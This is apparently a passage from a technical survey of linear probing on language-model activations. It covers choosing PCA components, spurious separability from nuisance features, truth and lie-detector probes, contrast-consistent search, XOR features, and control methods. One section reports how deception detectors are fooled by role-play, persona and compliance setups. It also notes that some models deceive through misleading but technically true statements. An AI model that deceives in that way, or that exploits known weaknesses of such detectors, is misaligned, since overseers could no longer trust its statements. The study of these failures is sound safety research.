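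| Components, $k$ | LLaVA itself | Mean of five other models | Mean without GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67.06 | 48.69 | 50.16 |
| 128 | 68.02 | 49.37 | 50.62 |
| 256 | 67.73 | 49.12 | 50.89 |
| 512 | 68.30 | 47.04 | 49.53 |

LLaVA's own score is highest at 512 components, where the average for the other models is lowest. A plausible reason is that the other models' activations predict LLaVA's low-variance components poorly, so the extra components add mostly noise to the probe's input.

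The evidence for a peak at 128 is weak. A single model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, accounts for more than 60% of the drop from 128 to 512 components, and without it the peak moves to 256. Shi and colleagues trained one probe for each $k$, so differences of less than a point may be noise. They also reused LLaVA's threshold for every model, so a poorly fitting threshold could cause part of the drop.

A probe of the same design, trained on LLaVA without PCA, had a higher F1 than the probe with 256 components (68.69 against 67.73) but a slightly lower AUROC (93.04% against 93.35%). These differences are small, and which probe looks better depends on the metric.

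### PCA regression against ridge on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 two-class datasets on subjects ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B ($d = 3{,}584$), with up to 1,024 training examples. Their baselines included ridge logistic regression, PCA followed by unpenalised logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They chose from ten settings for each method. The settings were values of $k$ from 1 to 100 for PCA and penalty strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude for ridge.

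Ridge logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC. This count of wins doesn't show how far behind PCA was. It also doesn't show whether PCA would help a probe that already has a ridge penalty, because the PCA version had no penalty. But it suggests that a researcher who can tune either PCA or the ridge penalty, but not both, should usually tune the penalty.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested training sets with as few as two examples and training sets with up to half the labels flipped at random. In theory, a small $k$ can help most when labels are few or noisy, but these experiments have no separate results for PCA. With few examples, they reported the test score of whichever of the five baselines did best on validation data. With flipped labels, they compared only ridge logistic regression and a probe on sparse autoencoder features.

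### Four labelled examples

A method that includes PCA can do well with very few labels for reasons other than PCA. *P2LD* (Inoue, 2026) detects hallucinated answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B ($d = 2{,}048$) and gpt-oss-20b ($d = 2{,}880$). It averages the activations over the answer's tokens and takes the difference between each layer and the next. For each difference, it keeps enough principal components to retain 95% of the variance, then uses partial least squares to reduce them to a single number. A ridge logistic regression combines the numbers from all the layer differences (47 for Qwen3).

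The comparison was with SAPLMA, a neural network with three hidden layers that reads one layer of the transformer. This table shows AUROC on 1,000 test answers. The results for 4 and 32 labels are averages over five random draws.

| Labelled answers, $n$ | Qwen3: P2LD | Qwen3: SAPLMA | gpt-oss: P2LD | gpt-oss: SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
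| 4,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Inoue includes PCA to reduce overfitting, but PCA can't reduce it much with four examples. Four texts have at most three components per layer, and the 95% rule probably keeps most or all of them. If it keeps all of them, partial least squares gives the same result as it would without PCA, unless the software rescales the components first. With two classes, that result is the score from the difference of means. The advantage over SAPLMA therefore probably comes from using a very simple probe at every layer, whereas SAPLMA fits more than half a million weights at one layer.

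Quaremba and colleagues test the effect of having few labels more directly. They computed the principal components from all 1,500 training texts, then trained probes on as few as 10 labelled ones. Scores came close to their peak with 10 to 100 labels, and the pattern was almost the same without PCA. A ridge probe on the full activations apparently did just as well, even though having many texts for PCA and few labels should favour a small $k$.

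### Why most differences are small

One reason is that the probe without PCA usually has a ridge penalty, which already suppresses the low-variance components. None of these studies compares PCA with an unpenalised linear probe on the full activations, where PCA would have more overfitting to prevent.

Some tasks are also too easy to reveal a difference. On four of Quaremba and colleagues' datasets, AUROC was 1.000 both with and without PCA.

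The leading components often contain much of the information about the label. In Quaremba and colleagues' plots of Wikipedia text, the first two components already separate human from machine writing at layer 6. Kazei distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy using two components. The main probe, which used 16, reached 89.4%, and always predicting "wrong answer" would give 73.2%. Removing components reduces performance more when the classes differ more subtly. Cutting from 100 components to 10 lowered Quaremba and colleagues' AUROC by 0.05 for summaries, but by 0.12 for human text that a model had only restyled.

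The same information can also lie along several directions, so PCA can discard one without affecting the score. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction that makes the model start its answer like a refusal. The closest direction within the 16 PCA components had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to it. Yet when Kazei mixed the missing direction back into the probe, AUROC stayed at 0.944 or fell. A score that stays flat as PCA removes dimensions is therefore poor evidence that PCA kept every direction related to the property.

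### What a flat curve leaves open

Most of these sweeps appear in appendices as checks on a value of $k$ the researchers had already chosen. Researchers may be more likely to publish a check that supports their choice, so the published curves may be flatter than typical ones.

The sweeps also test mostly on texts from the same source as the training data, although a component that helps on those texts can hurt on texts from other sources. Quaremba and colleagues emphasise how well their probes transfer to new domains, languages and writing tasks, but they varied $k$ only within each dataset. Shi and colleagues tested transfer only between models answering the same questions.

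A curve can also be flat because the leading components contain a nuisance feature. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while human-written texts more often ended in a space. A probe on the last token could use that difference at almost any $k$, so its score would stay high.

Apart from the Pythia experiments, these studies provide almost no evidence about how the best $k$ changes with the number of labels, because they usually vary $k$ at one value of $n$, or vary $n$ at one value of $k$.

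### Choosing the number of components

The safest approach is to tune the number of components, $k$, and to include the full activations without PCA as an option. A reasonable grid is 4, 16, 64 and 256 components plus the full activations, leaving out any $k$ that requires more components than the training set can provide. The ridge penalty needs tuning separately for each option, because a probe with more components usually needs a stronger penalty. Otherwise, the comparison could favour a small $k$ only because the penalty was too weak for the full activations. The tuning must not use the test texts.

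If several options score about the same, skipping PCA is the better default for a detector, because it leaves one less setting to choose and can't discard information about the property being detected. A small $k$ makes sense when storage or compute for repeated training is limited, or when it consistently scores better across different random splits.

The validation texts should resemble the texts the probe will run on. Someone who tuned Shi and colleagues' probe on LLaVA alone would have picked 512 components, which was the worst of the four values for the other models.

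Tuning may be impossible with very few labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most methods had perfect validation scores at the smallest training sizes, so validation couldn't distinguish between them. In that case, it is better to choose a simple probe in advance, such as the difference of means or a strongly penalised ridge probe on the full activations.

Noisy validation labels cause a similar problem. If the classes are balanced and a random fraction $f$ of the validation labels is flipped, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes, on average,

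$$\tfrac12 + (1-2f)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

With 40% of the labels flipped, a real AUROC difference of 0.05 between two values of $k$ shrinks to a measured difference of 0.01. With about 200 validation texts, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.04. Two probes scored on the same texts share some of that error, but the choice of $k$ would still be largely luck. A small set of carefully checked validation labels could be more useful than a large noisy one.

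Researchers should report the whole curve, including the result without PCA, not just the best $k$. They should also report $n$, $d$, the scaling, the penalty, the texts used for PCA and the variation between runs. It helps to show the curve at one fixed layer as well as at the best layer for each $k$.

If the curve of score against $k$ is still rising at the largest $k$, the discarded components probably contain useful information. If it peaks and then falls, the later components may be adding noise that the penalty doesn't control. If two or three components are enough for a nearly perfect score, the classes differ in something that varies strongly across the texts, and the researcher should check whether that is the intended property or something simpler, such as length or format.

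## What a probe may read instead of the intended property

A probe can separate two classes without detecting the intended property. This spurious separability has two causes. If the activations have too many dimensions for the number of texts, the probe can fit chance patterns in the training sample. The probe can also rely on a nuisance feature that correlates with the label, such as length, format or source.

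A probe that has fitted accidental patterns in its training texts performs at chance on independent test texts. But researchers tend to collect all their texts in one way and then split them into training and test sets, so a nuisance feature usually recurs in the test texts. A probe that relies on that feature can get a perfect test score, and collecting more texts in the same way won't lower it.

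Chance patterns and nuisance features also need different remedies. More texts, fewer dimensions or a stronger regularization penalty make it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. To stop the probe from relying on a nuisance feature, the researcher has to change the dataset so that the feature no longer correlates with the label.

PCA mainly helps against chance correlations in the training data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that least-squares probes without a regularization penalty put most of their weight on directions with little variance. The covariance of these directions with the target is no larger than sampling error and doesn't replicate on new prompts. PCA discards such directions. But it discards a nuisance feature only if that feature varies less than the components the researcher keeps, and differences in format or source often account for more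 variance than the intended property does.

### True statements from one website

Suppose a researcher collects 200 true statements, all from one website, and 200 false ones, all from another. The difference between the websites shifts the average activation by 10 along one direction, and truth shifts it by 3 along a perpendicular direction. Everything else is noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates.

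In this dataset, website and truth always change together, so the difference between the class means combines both. It has length $\sqrt{10^2+3^2} \approx 10.4$, and the website accounts for 92% of its squared length. The activations vary far more along the direction of this difference than along any other, so the first principal component lies close to that direction.

The table shows the expected accuracy of a difference-of-means probe on the full activations and on the top two components. For comparison, the first two rows show the accuracy when the researcher assigns the labels by tossing a coin.

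| Labels and dimensions | Training texts | New texts, collected the same way | New texts, first website only | New texts, websites swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, all 4,096 | 100% | 50% | – | – |
| Coin toss, top two components | 53% | 50% | – | – |
| One website per label, all 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| One website per label, top two components | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

When labels are assigned by coin toss, PCA removes nearly all of the probe's spurious training accuracy, and a held-out test reveals the rest. Neither helps when all the true statements come from one website and all the false ones from another. The probe then fails only when the researcher tests it on statements whose website doesn't predict whether they are true. When every test statement comes from the website that supplied the true ones in training, the probe labels nearly all of them true. Its AUROC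 on these statements is 0.70 because it gives truth some weight, but a probe that used only truth would reach 0.98.

Discarding the first component wouldn't help either. It contains the truth direction as well as the website direction, so the researcher would lose both.

In real activations, an irrelevant feature can be more prominent than the intended one. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. In the top three principal components of Chinchilla-70B's activations, the prompts grouped most prominently by the added word and less prominently by the review's sentiment.

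### Reasoning mode or task format

A study of reasoning by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, closely resembles the website example. They asked whether Qwen3-14B ($d = 5{,}120$) has separate internal representations for three kinds of reasoning, and took 250 tasks for each kind from a different benchmark:

- **Deductive** reasoning, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, came from LogiQA 2.0, with four answer options per task.
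- **Inductive** reasoning, which generalises from observations, came from the science questions in ARC-Challenge, most of which also have four options.
- **Abductive** reasoning, which looks for the best explanation, came from αNLI, with two options.

A ridge logistic probe on the last token of the prompt classified tasks by kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40 in five-fold cross-validation. Excess dimensions can't explain this accuracy, because it was measured on held-out tasks. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark would have the same labels and also score 100%. With the two-option tasks removed, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, but those benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, syntax and subject, which the probe may be reading instead.

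Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the activations. They fitted a ridge regression that predicts each activation from the task's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

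The residual analysis can't support that conclusion, because it would give practically the same result if the model represented reasoning perfectly. An unpenalized regression that includes the benchmark as an input predicts each benchmark's average activation exactly. Subtracting its predictions leaves every benchmark, and therefore every kind of reasoning, with an average of zero on all coordinates. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that a linear probe can then do no better than a constant guess.

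Cross-entropy and similar losses are convex, so replacing every activation with its class mean can't increase a linear probe's average loss. If all the class means are equal, the probe gives every text the same output after this replacement, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant. Conversely, if no linear probe can beat the best constant, the class means are equal.

In the website example, subtracting each website's average would remove both the shift of 10 due to the website and the shift of 3 due to truth. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real signal. They suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length, but leave this to future work.

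*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when the classes have equal mean activations, nonlinear probes may still recover the label, and some linear scores may still have an AUROC different from 0.5. For example, scores of 1, 1 and −2 in one class and 0, 0 and 0 in the other have equal means but an AUROC of 0.67.

The other evidence from Sahoo and colleagues is also inconclusive. In a steering test, they added the difference between two class means to the activations while the model retried at most 15 tasks it had previously got wrong. The model answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions apparently did at least as well, which gives $p = (5+1)/(20+1) = 0.286$. With 15 tasks, the gap is little more than one task, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

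They also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind of reasoning. The description of the intended kind was the closest in 42.5% of cases, which they treat as only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance. If that result covers all 750 tasks, it is about five standard errors above chance, though differences in format could also cause the excess.

The experiment therefore shows that the perfect score is not evidence of separate representations of reasoning, though the model may still have them. Testing for them would require tasks of all three kinds in the same format and from the same source.

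### Lie detectors and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified nuisance features by building datasets in which each one points away from the truth. They tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, all of them linear.

Their main dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered yes-or-no factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once in one of 15 roles that reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this form the dataset has the same flaw as the website example, because the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) predicts the label perfectly. So they also placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

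Three smaller tests oppose truth to a single nuisance feature:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the system prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes a falsehood, such as $7 \times 6 = 13$, but might not express it.
- **Compliance:** the user asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them and the right one doesn't.

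The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, with each probe identified by its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues adapted the second row from the first. A value near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every false answer above the true ones.

| Training data | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
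| The same, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful (PCA) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
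| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some probes do much worse when both answers have the same prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe, introduced in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), falls from 0.90 to 0.33. The probe trained on pairs that share a prompt hardly changes. Because it couldn't use the prompt to predict the label during training, this result suggests that matching the prompts helps. Matching prompts doesn't protect against other nuisance features, since the same probe has the lowest compliance score in the table.

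On the compliance test, every earlier probe except one scores well below 0.5. The exception seems to be reversed, since it scores 0.20 on ordinary role-play and 0.00 on persona belief. The low scores on the compliance test show that compliance, or something closely related to it, influences these probes more than truth does. A probe can still give truth some weight and score near 0. For example, the website probe gives truth some weight but misclassifies every text when the websites are swapped.

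The new probe's training data include questions for which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. The false answer then both follows the instruction and is likely, so the probe cannot use either feature as a substitute for truth. The perfect scores on the three small tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The role-play result is better evidence because the training data contain no role-play, although a role-play prompt also pushes the model towards a false answer.

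They don't claim to have found every nuisance feature. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly 1 on all three small tests but only 0.17 on role-play with a shared prompt, so something else must have caused the low score.

Whether these results count as failures depends partly on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs would be wrong by this definition, but it might be correctly reading what the current character believes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also discusses how a probe may find what is judged true from some perspective other than the model's own.

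A probe that detects false statements can also miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which even a perfect truth probe would not flag.

### The dispute over truth probes

The argument about what truth probes read goes back to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on LLaMA-30B's activations to classify statements as true or false, then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At layer 52 of 60, accuracy was 81% on scientific facts but 37% on negated ones. For statements about companies, it fell from 74% to 43%.

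An accuracy of 37%, well below chance, suggests that the probe had learned a property such as whether the parts of a statement belong together, whose link to truth often reverses when the statement is negated. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 60%.

They also argued more generally that no dataset with reliable labels can rule out every property a probe might detect instead of truth. A researcher can train a probe only on statements with known labels, which excludes most contested or ambiguous ones. Among the remaining statements, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online or acceptable to scientists, so a probe for any of these would pass the usual tests. Adding negations removes only one alternative.

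The replies have mostly addressed negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that generalisation depends more on the language model than on the probe, but it uses a lenient criterion for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with a separate direction related to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This explains why a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, and suggests that training on both should help.

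The general argument still stands. For example, the questions in the role-play dataset concern well-established facts, so even the new probe's high score doesn't show whether it detects truth or scientific consensus. Levinstein and Herrmann's follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes that a belief-like representation should be accurate and coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and influence what the model does.

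### Probes trained without labels

If reliable labels are the obstacle, a probe that needs none might avoid it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed, starts from pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question. For example, $x^+$ might end in "Yes" and $x^-$ in "No". The method looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2,$$

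summed over all pairs. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that many properties besides truth satisfy these conditions. If $h$ is any feature of the question that is either 0 or 1, setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms exactly zero. The loss is therefore no lower for truth than for any other such feature, and which one the method finds depends on how prominent each is in the activations.

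In an experiment that added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to reviews, three unsupervised methods (CCS, PCA and clustering) classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. PCA and clustering mostly recovered the added word, as did many of the CCS probes. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Levinstein and Herrmann found something similar with LLaMA-30B, where their CCS probes had low loss but an accuracy of 50% to 57%, usually because the probes had learned which statements contained a negation.

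*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial remedy, which is to group the pairs by their most prominent features and standardise each group separately. This removes differences between groups such as "Banana" and "Shed", but it works only if the clusters capture the distracting feature and not the property itself. Where labels exist, using them is a more direct solution. An ordinary logistic regression trained on them worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

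### XOR features

In the "Banana" experiment, both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same score and have a high loss. The probe must instead detect whether a text either ends in "Banana" or gives the negative answer, but not both, which is called an exclusive or (XOR). A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from two separate directions, so the transformer must already represent it along a third.

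In the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, set out to disprove the claim that LLMs represent such XORs and found that it was right. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of them negated, and took activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. On held-out statements, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a combination with no obvious use to the model. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes did no better than the 75% accuracy that a linear probe can reach without an XOR direction.

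XOR features can mislead a probe even when its training data contain no confound in the usual sense. Suppose that none of the training statements are negated. Truth and "truth XOR negation" then have identical labels, and a probe will use both. On negated statements, the XOR feature reverses. Let truth separate the classes by $A$ standard deviations and the XOR feature by $B$, along perpendicular directions. A difference-of-means probe with plenty of training texts then separates negated statements by

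$$\frac{A^2 - B^2}{\sqrt{A^2 + B^2}}.$$

If $A = 3$ and $B = 1.5$, AUROC falls only from 0.99 to 0.92. If $A = B$, it falls to 0.5. If $A = 1.5$ and $B = 3$, it falls to 0.08, so the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

For statements about cities, "truth XOR negation" is whether the city and the country belong together. Recent experiments are consistent with the balance between this feature and truth changing across layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they generalised well in the middle layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same reversal in two models that had only been pretrained. Other probes decoded the truth of every negated statement in those models, so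 the information was present, but the probes trained on simple statements had found a different direction.

PCA might help in some of these cases. In Marks's plots, the directions for "not" and "Alice" were the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. Keeping only the first five components would have removed most of the XOR. But this wouldn't remove an XOR feature with high variance, and "city and country belong together" may be such a feature in early layers.

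Including negated statements in the training data is safer. If half the true statements and half the false ones are negated, the XOR feature has the same average in both classes, and a difference-of-means probe gives it no weight. Marks worried that a researcher can't balance every feature that a transformer might combine with truth. Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that basic features probably vary more than arbitrary combinations of them, so most combinations should do little harm. Marks's results fit this view. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", while transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse.

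## Controls for spurious separability

Most controls for spurious separability repeat the experiment in a way that stops the intended property from producing a good score. If the score stays high, something else must explain it. Each control detects only certain faults. For example, shuffling the labels, probably the most familiar control, can't detect a nuisance feature.

### Shuffled labels

The researcher shuffles the labels among the texts, then repeats every step from scaling to testing. Because the shuffled labels carry no information about the texts, a high training score shows how easily the probe can fit chance patterns. A held-out score well above chance points to leakage, for example from choosing features using the test labels.

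Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used a random-label control with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They replaced each image with a black one and trained probes to detect the change from the activation at the last text token. They standardised the activations, kept 128 principal components and fitted a logistic regression. At the best layer, balanced accuracy was at least 0.99 in all nine models. They then took 1,000 activations from questions with real images in three of the models, randomly labelled half of them 1, and repeated the same steps. Accuracy averaged 0.486, 0.485 and 0.478 over the layers of the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores from random labels.

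Hong and Quan also conclude that the signal is specific to "the presence vs. absence of visual content". This control can't show that, because a black image also differs from a photograph in brightness and texture. They found that images of random noise were just as easy to distinguish from photographs, but noise differs from photographs in texture too.

Shuffling can't detect such differences because it breaks the link between the labels and everything in the texts, including any nuisance feature. In the earlier example of true and false statements from different websites, a probe that detects the website rather than truth gets 100% of held-out texts right. After shuffling, each website has about as many 1s as 0s, so detecting the website no longer helps, accuracy falls to 50%, and the probe passes the control by the largest possible margin.

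### Permutation tests

A single shuffle gives a noisy estimate of chance performance. A permutation test shuffles the labels $B$ times and compares the real score $T$ with the shuffled scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01. If the researcher reports the best of 40 layers, they must also select the best of all 40 for each shuffle, because the best of 40 chance results is usually above chance.

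A small $p$ is evidence that the labels are related to the activations in some way, but a nuisance feature can create that relation as easily as the intended property can. The website probe would therefore get the smallest possible $p$.

Shuffling labels only within groups can test for a known nuisance feature. If 80% of the true statements come from one website and 80% of the false ones from another, a probe that detects only the website is right 80% of the time. Shuffling all the labels together reduces its accuracy to 50%, which makes the probe appear to detect truth. Shuffling them separately within each website preserves the 80–20 split, so the probe still scores 80%, which shows that it has learned nothing beyond the website. In the original example, where each website supplies only one class, shuffling within websites changes nothing, and no analysis of that dataset can separate truth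 from website.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't explain their whole score.

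### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". They used activations from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always be tagged as an adjective. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

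Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows percentages for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network is far better at memorising arbitrary ones. The network's 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Restricting either probe to 10 dimensions hardly affects its accuracy on real tags but makes arbitrary tags harder to memorise. The probes learn these 10 dimensions from the labels, which PCA doesn't use.

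Control accuracy also depends on the activations. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that used a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a probe memorised the real task.

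Most probes for properties such as truth or deception classify whole texts. If every text is different, memorising labels doesn't help with new texts, and a control task becomes the same as shuffling labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks in this looser sense and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The website probe is a counterexample, since its selectivity would be 50 points, as high as a two-class task normally allows.

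A random-label control is more informative when all texts from the same template, topic or source get the same random label and the probe is tested on new texts from those groups. High accuracy then shows that the probe can identify the groups, so it could also use them to predict the real labels if those are unevenly spread among the groups.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how much effort the prediction takes. They imagine a sender who transmits the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5, and 6.6 bits for 0.01.

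Their online code divides the data into blocks that end at texts $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_m = n$. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, trains a probe on it, uses that probe to encode the second block, retrains on both, and so on. With $C$ classes, the total cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 C \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ texts. A short code means that the probe learned to predict the labels from few examples. Their alternative, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's weights to the cost of the labels, and gave similar results.

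They reused the tagging and control tasks with a network of two hidden layers. Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real | Online code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

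At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, but the real tags have a much shorter description length. Description length also penalises probes that are overconfident because they were trained on too few texts. A probe that always gives one of two labels probability 0.99, and is right half the time, needs 3.3 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for a probe that gives both labels probability 0.5.

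A nuisance feature can produce a very short code. In the website example, the difference between websites is larger than the difference between true and false statements, so a probe learns to detect the website from fewer texts. That probe would have a shorter description length than one that detects truth.

### The case for strong probes

Selectivity and description length both favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues objected to this preference in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between activations and labels, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. For any probe,

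$$H(y) - \text{average cost per new label} \;\le\; I(y;x),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the activation and $I(y;x)$ is the mutual information. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, so restricting probes only makes the estimate worse. They also point out that a transformer computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If the text is recoverable from the activations, the two contain exactly the same amount.

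Hewitt and Liang argue that if activations preserve the whole text, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task the text determines, so its success is little evidence about the transformer. Voita and Titov accept that mutual information limits compression, but consider a representation good only if simple probes can also use it.

The disagreement is mostly about what a probe is for. A detector should use whichever probe works best on new data, however complex, but a claim that a transformer makes a property easy to read requires a simple probe. With few labels, the two approaches often agree in practice, because a complex probe that overfits has a high loss on new texts and so gives a loose bound. Neither approach deals with confounds, since the website also provides information about the label.

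### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses features of the text, such as length, punctuation, word counts or short sequences of characters, instead of the transformer's activations. The researcher trains and tests it on the same splits as the probe. If it scores about as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of anything beyond those features.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applied this test to WikiMIA, a dataset for detecting whether a language model saw particular Wikipedia texts in training. The texts the model could have seen are older than the others, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. A classifier without access to the model separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of about 0.855. A probe could therefore do well on WikiMIA without detecting whether the model had seen a text.

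A baseline at chance rules out only the features it includes, and only in forms its classifier can use. A high baseline is also ambiguous, because surface features can be legitimate evidence, as when words like "wonderful" indicate a positive review. The experiment then can't show whether the probe found anything beyond those features.

### Untrained models and the embedding layer

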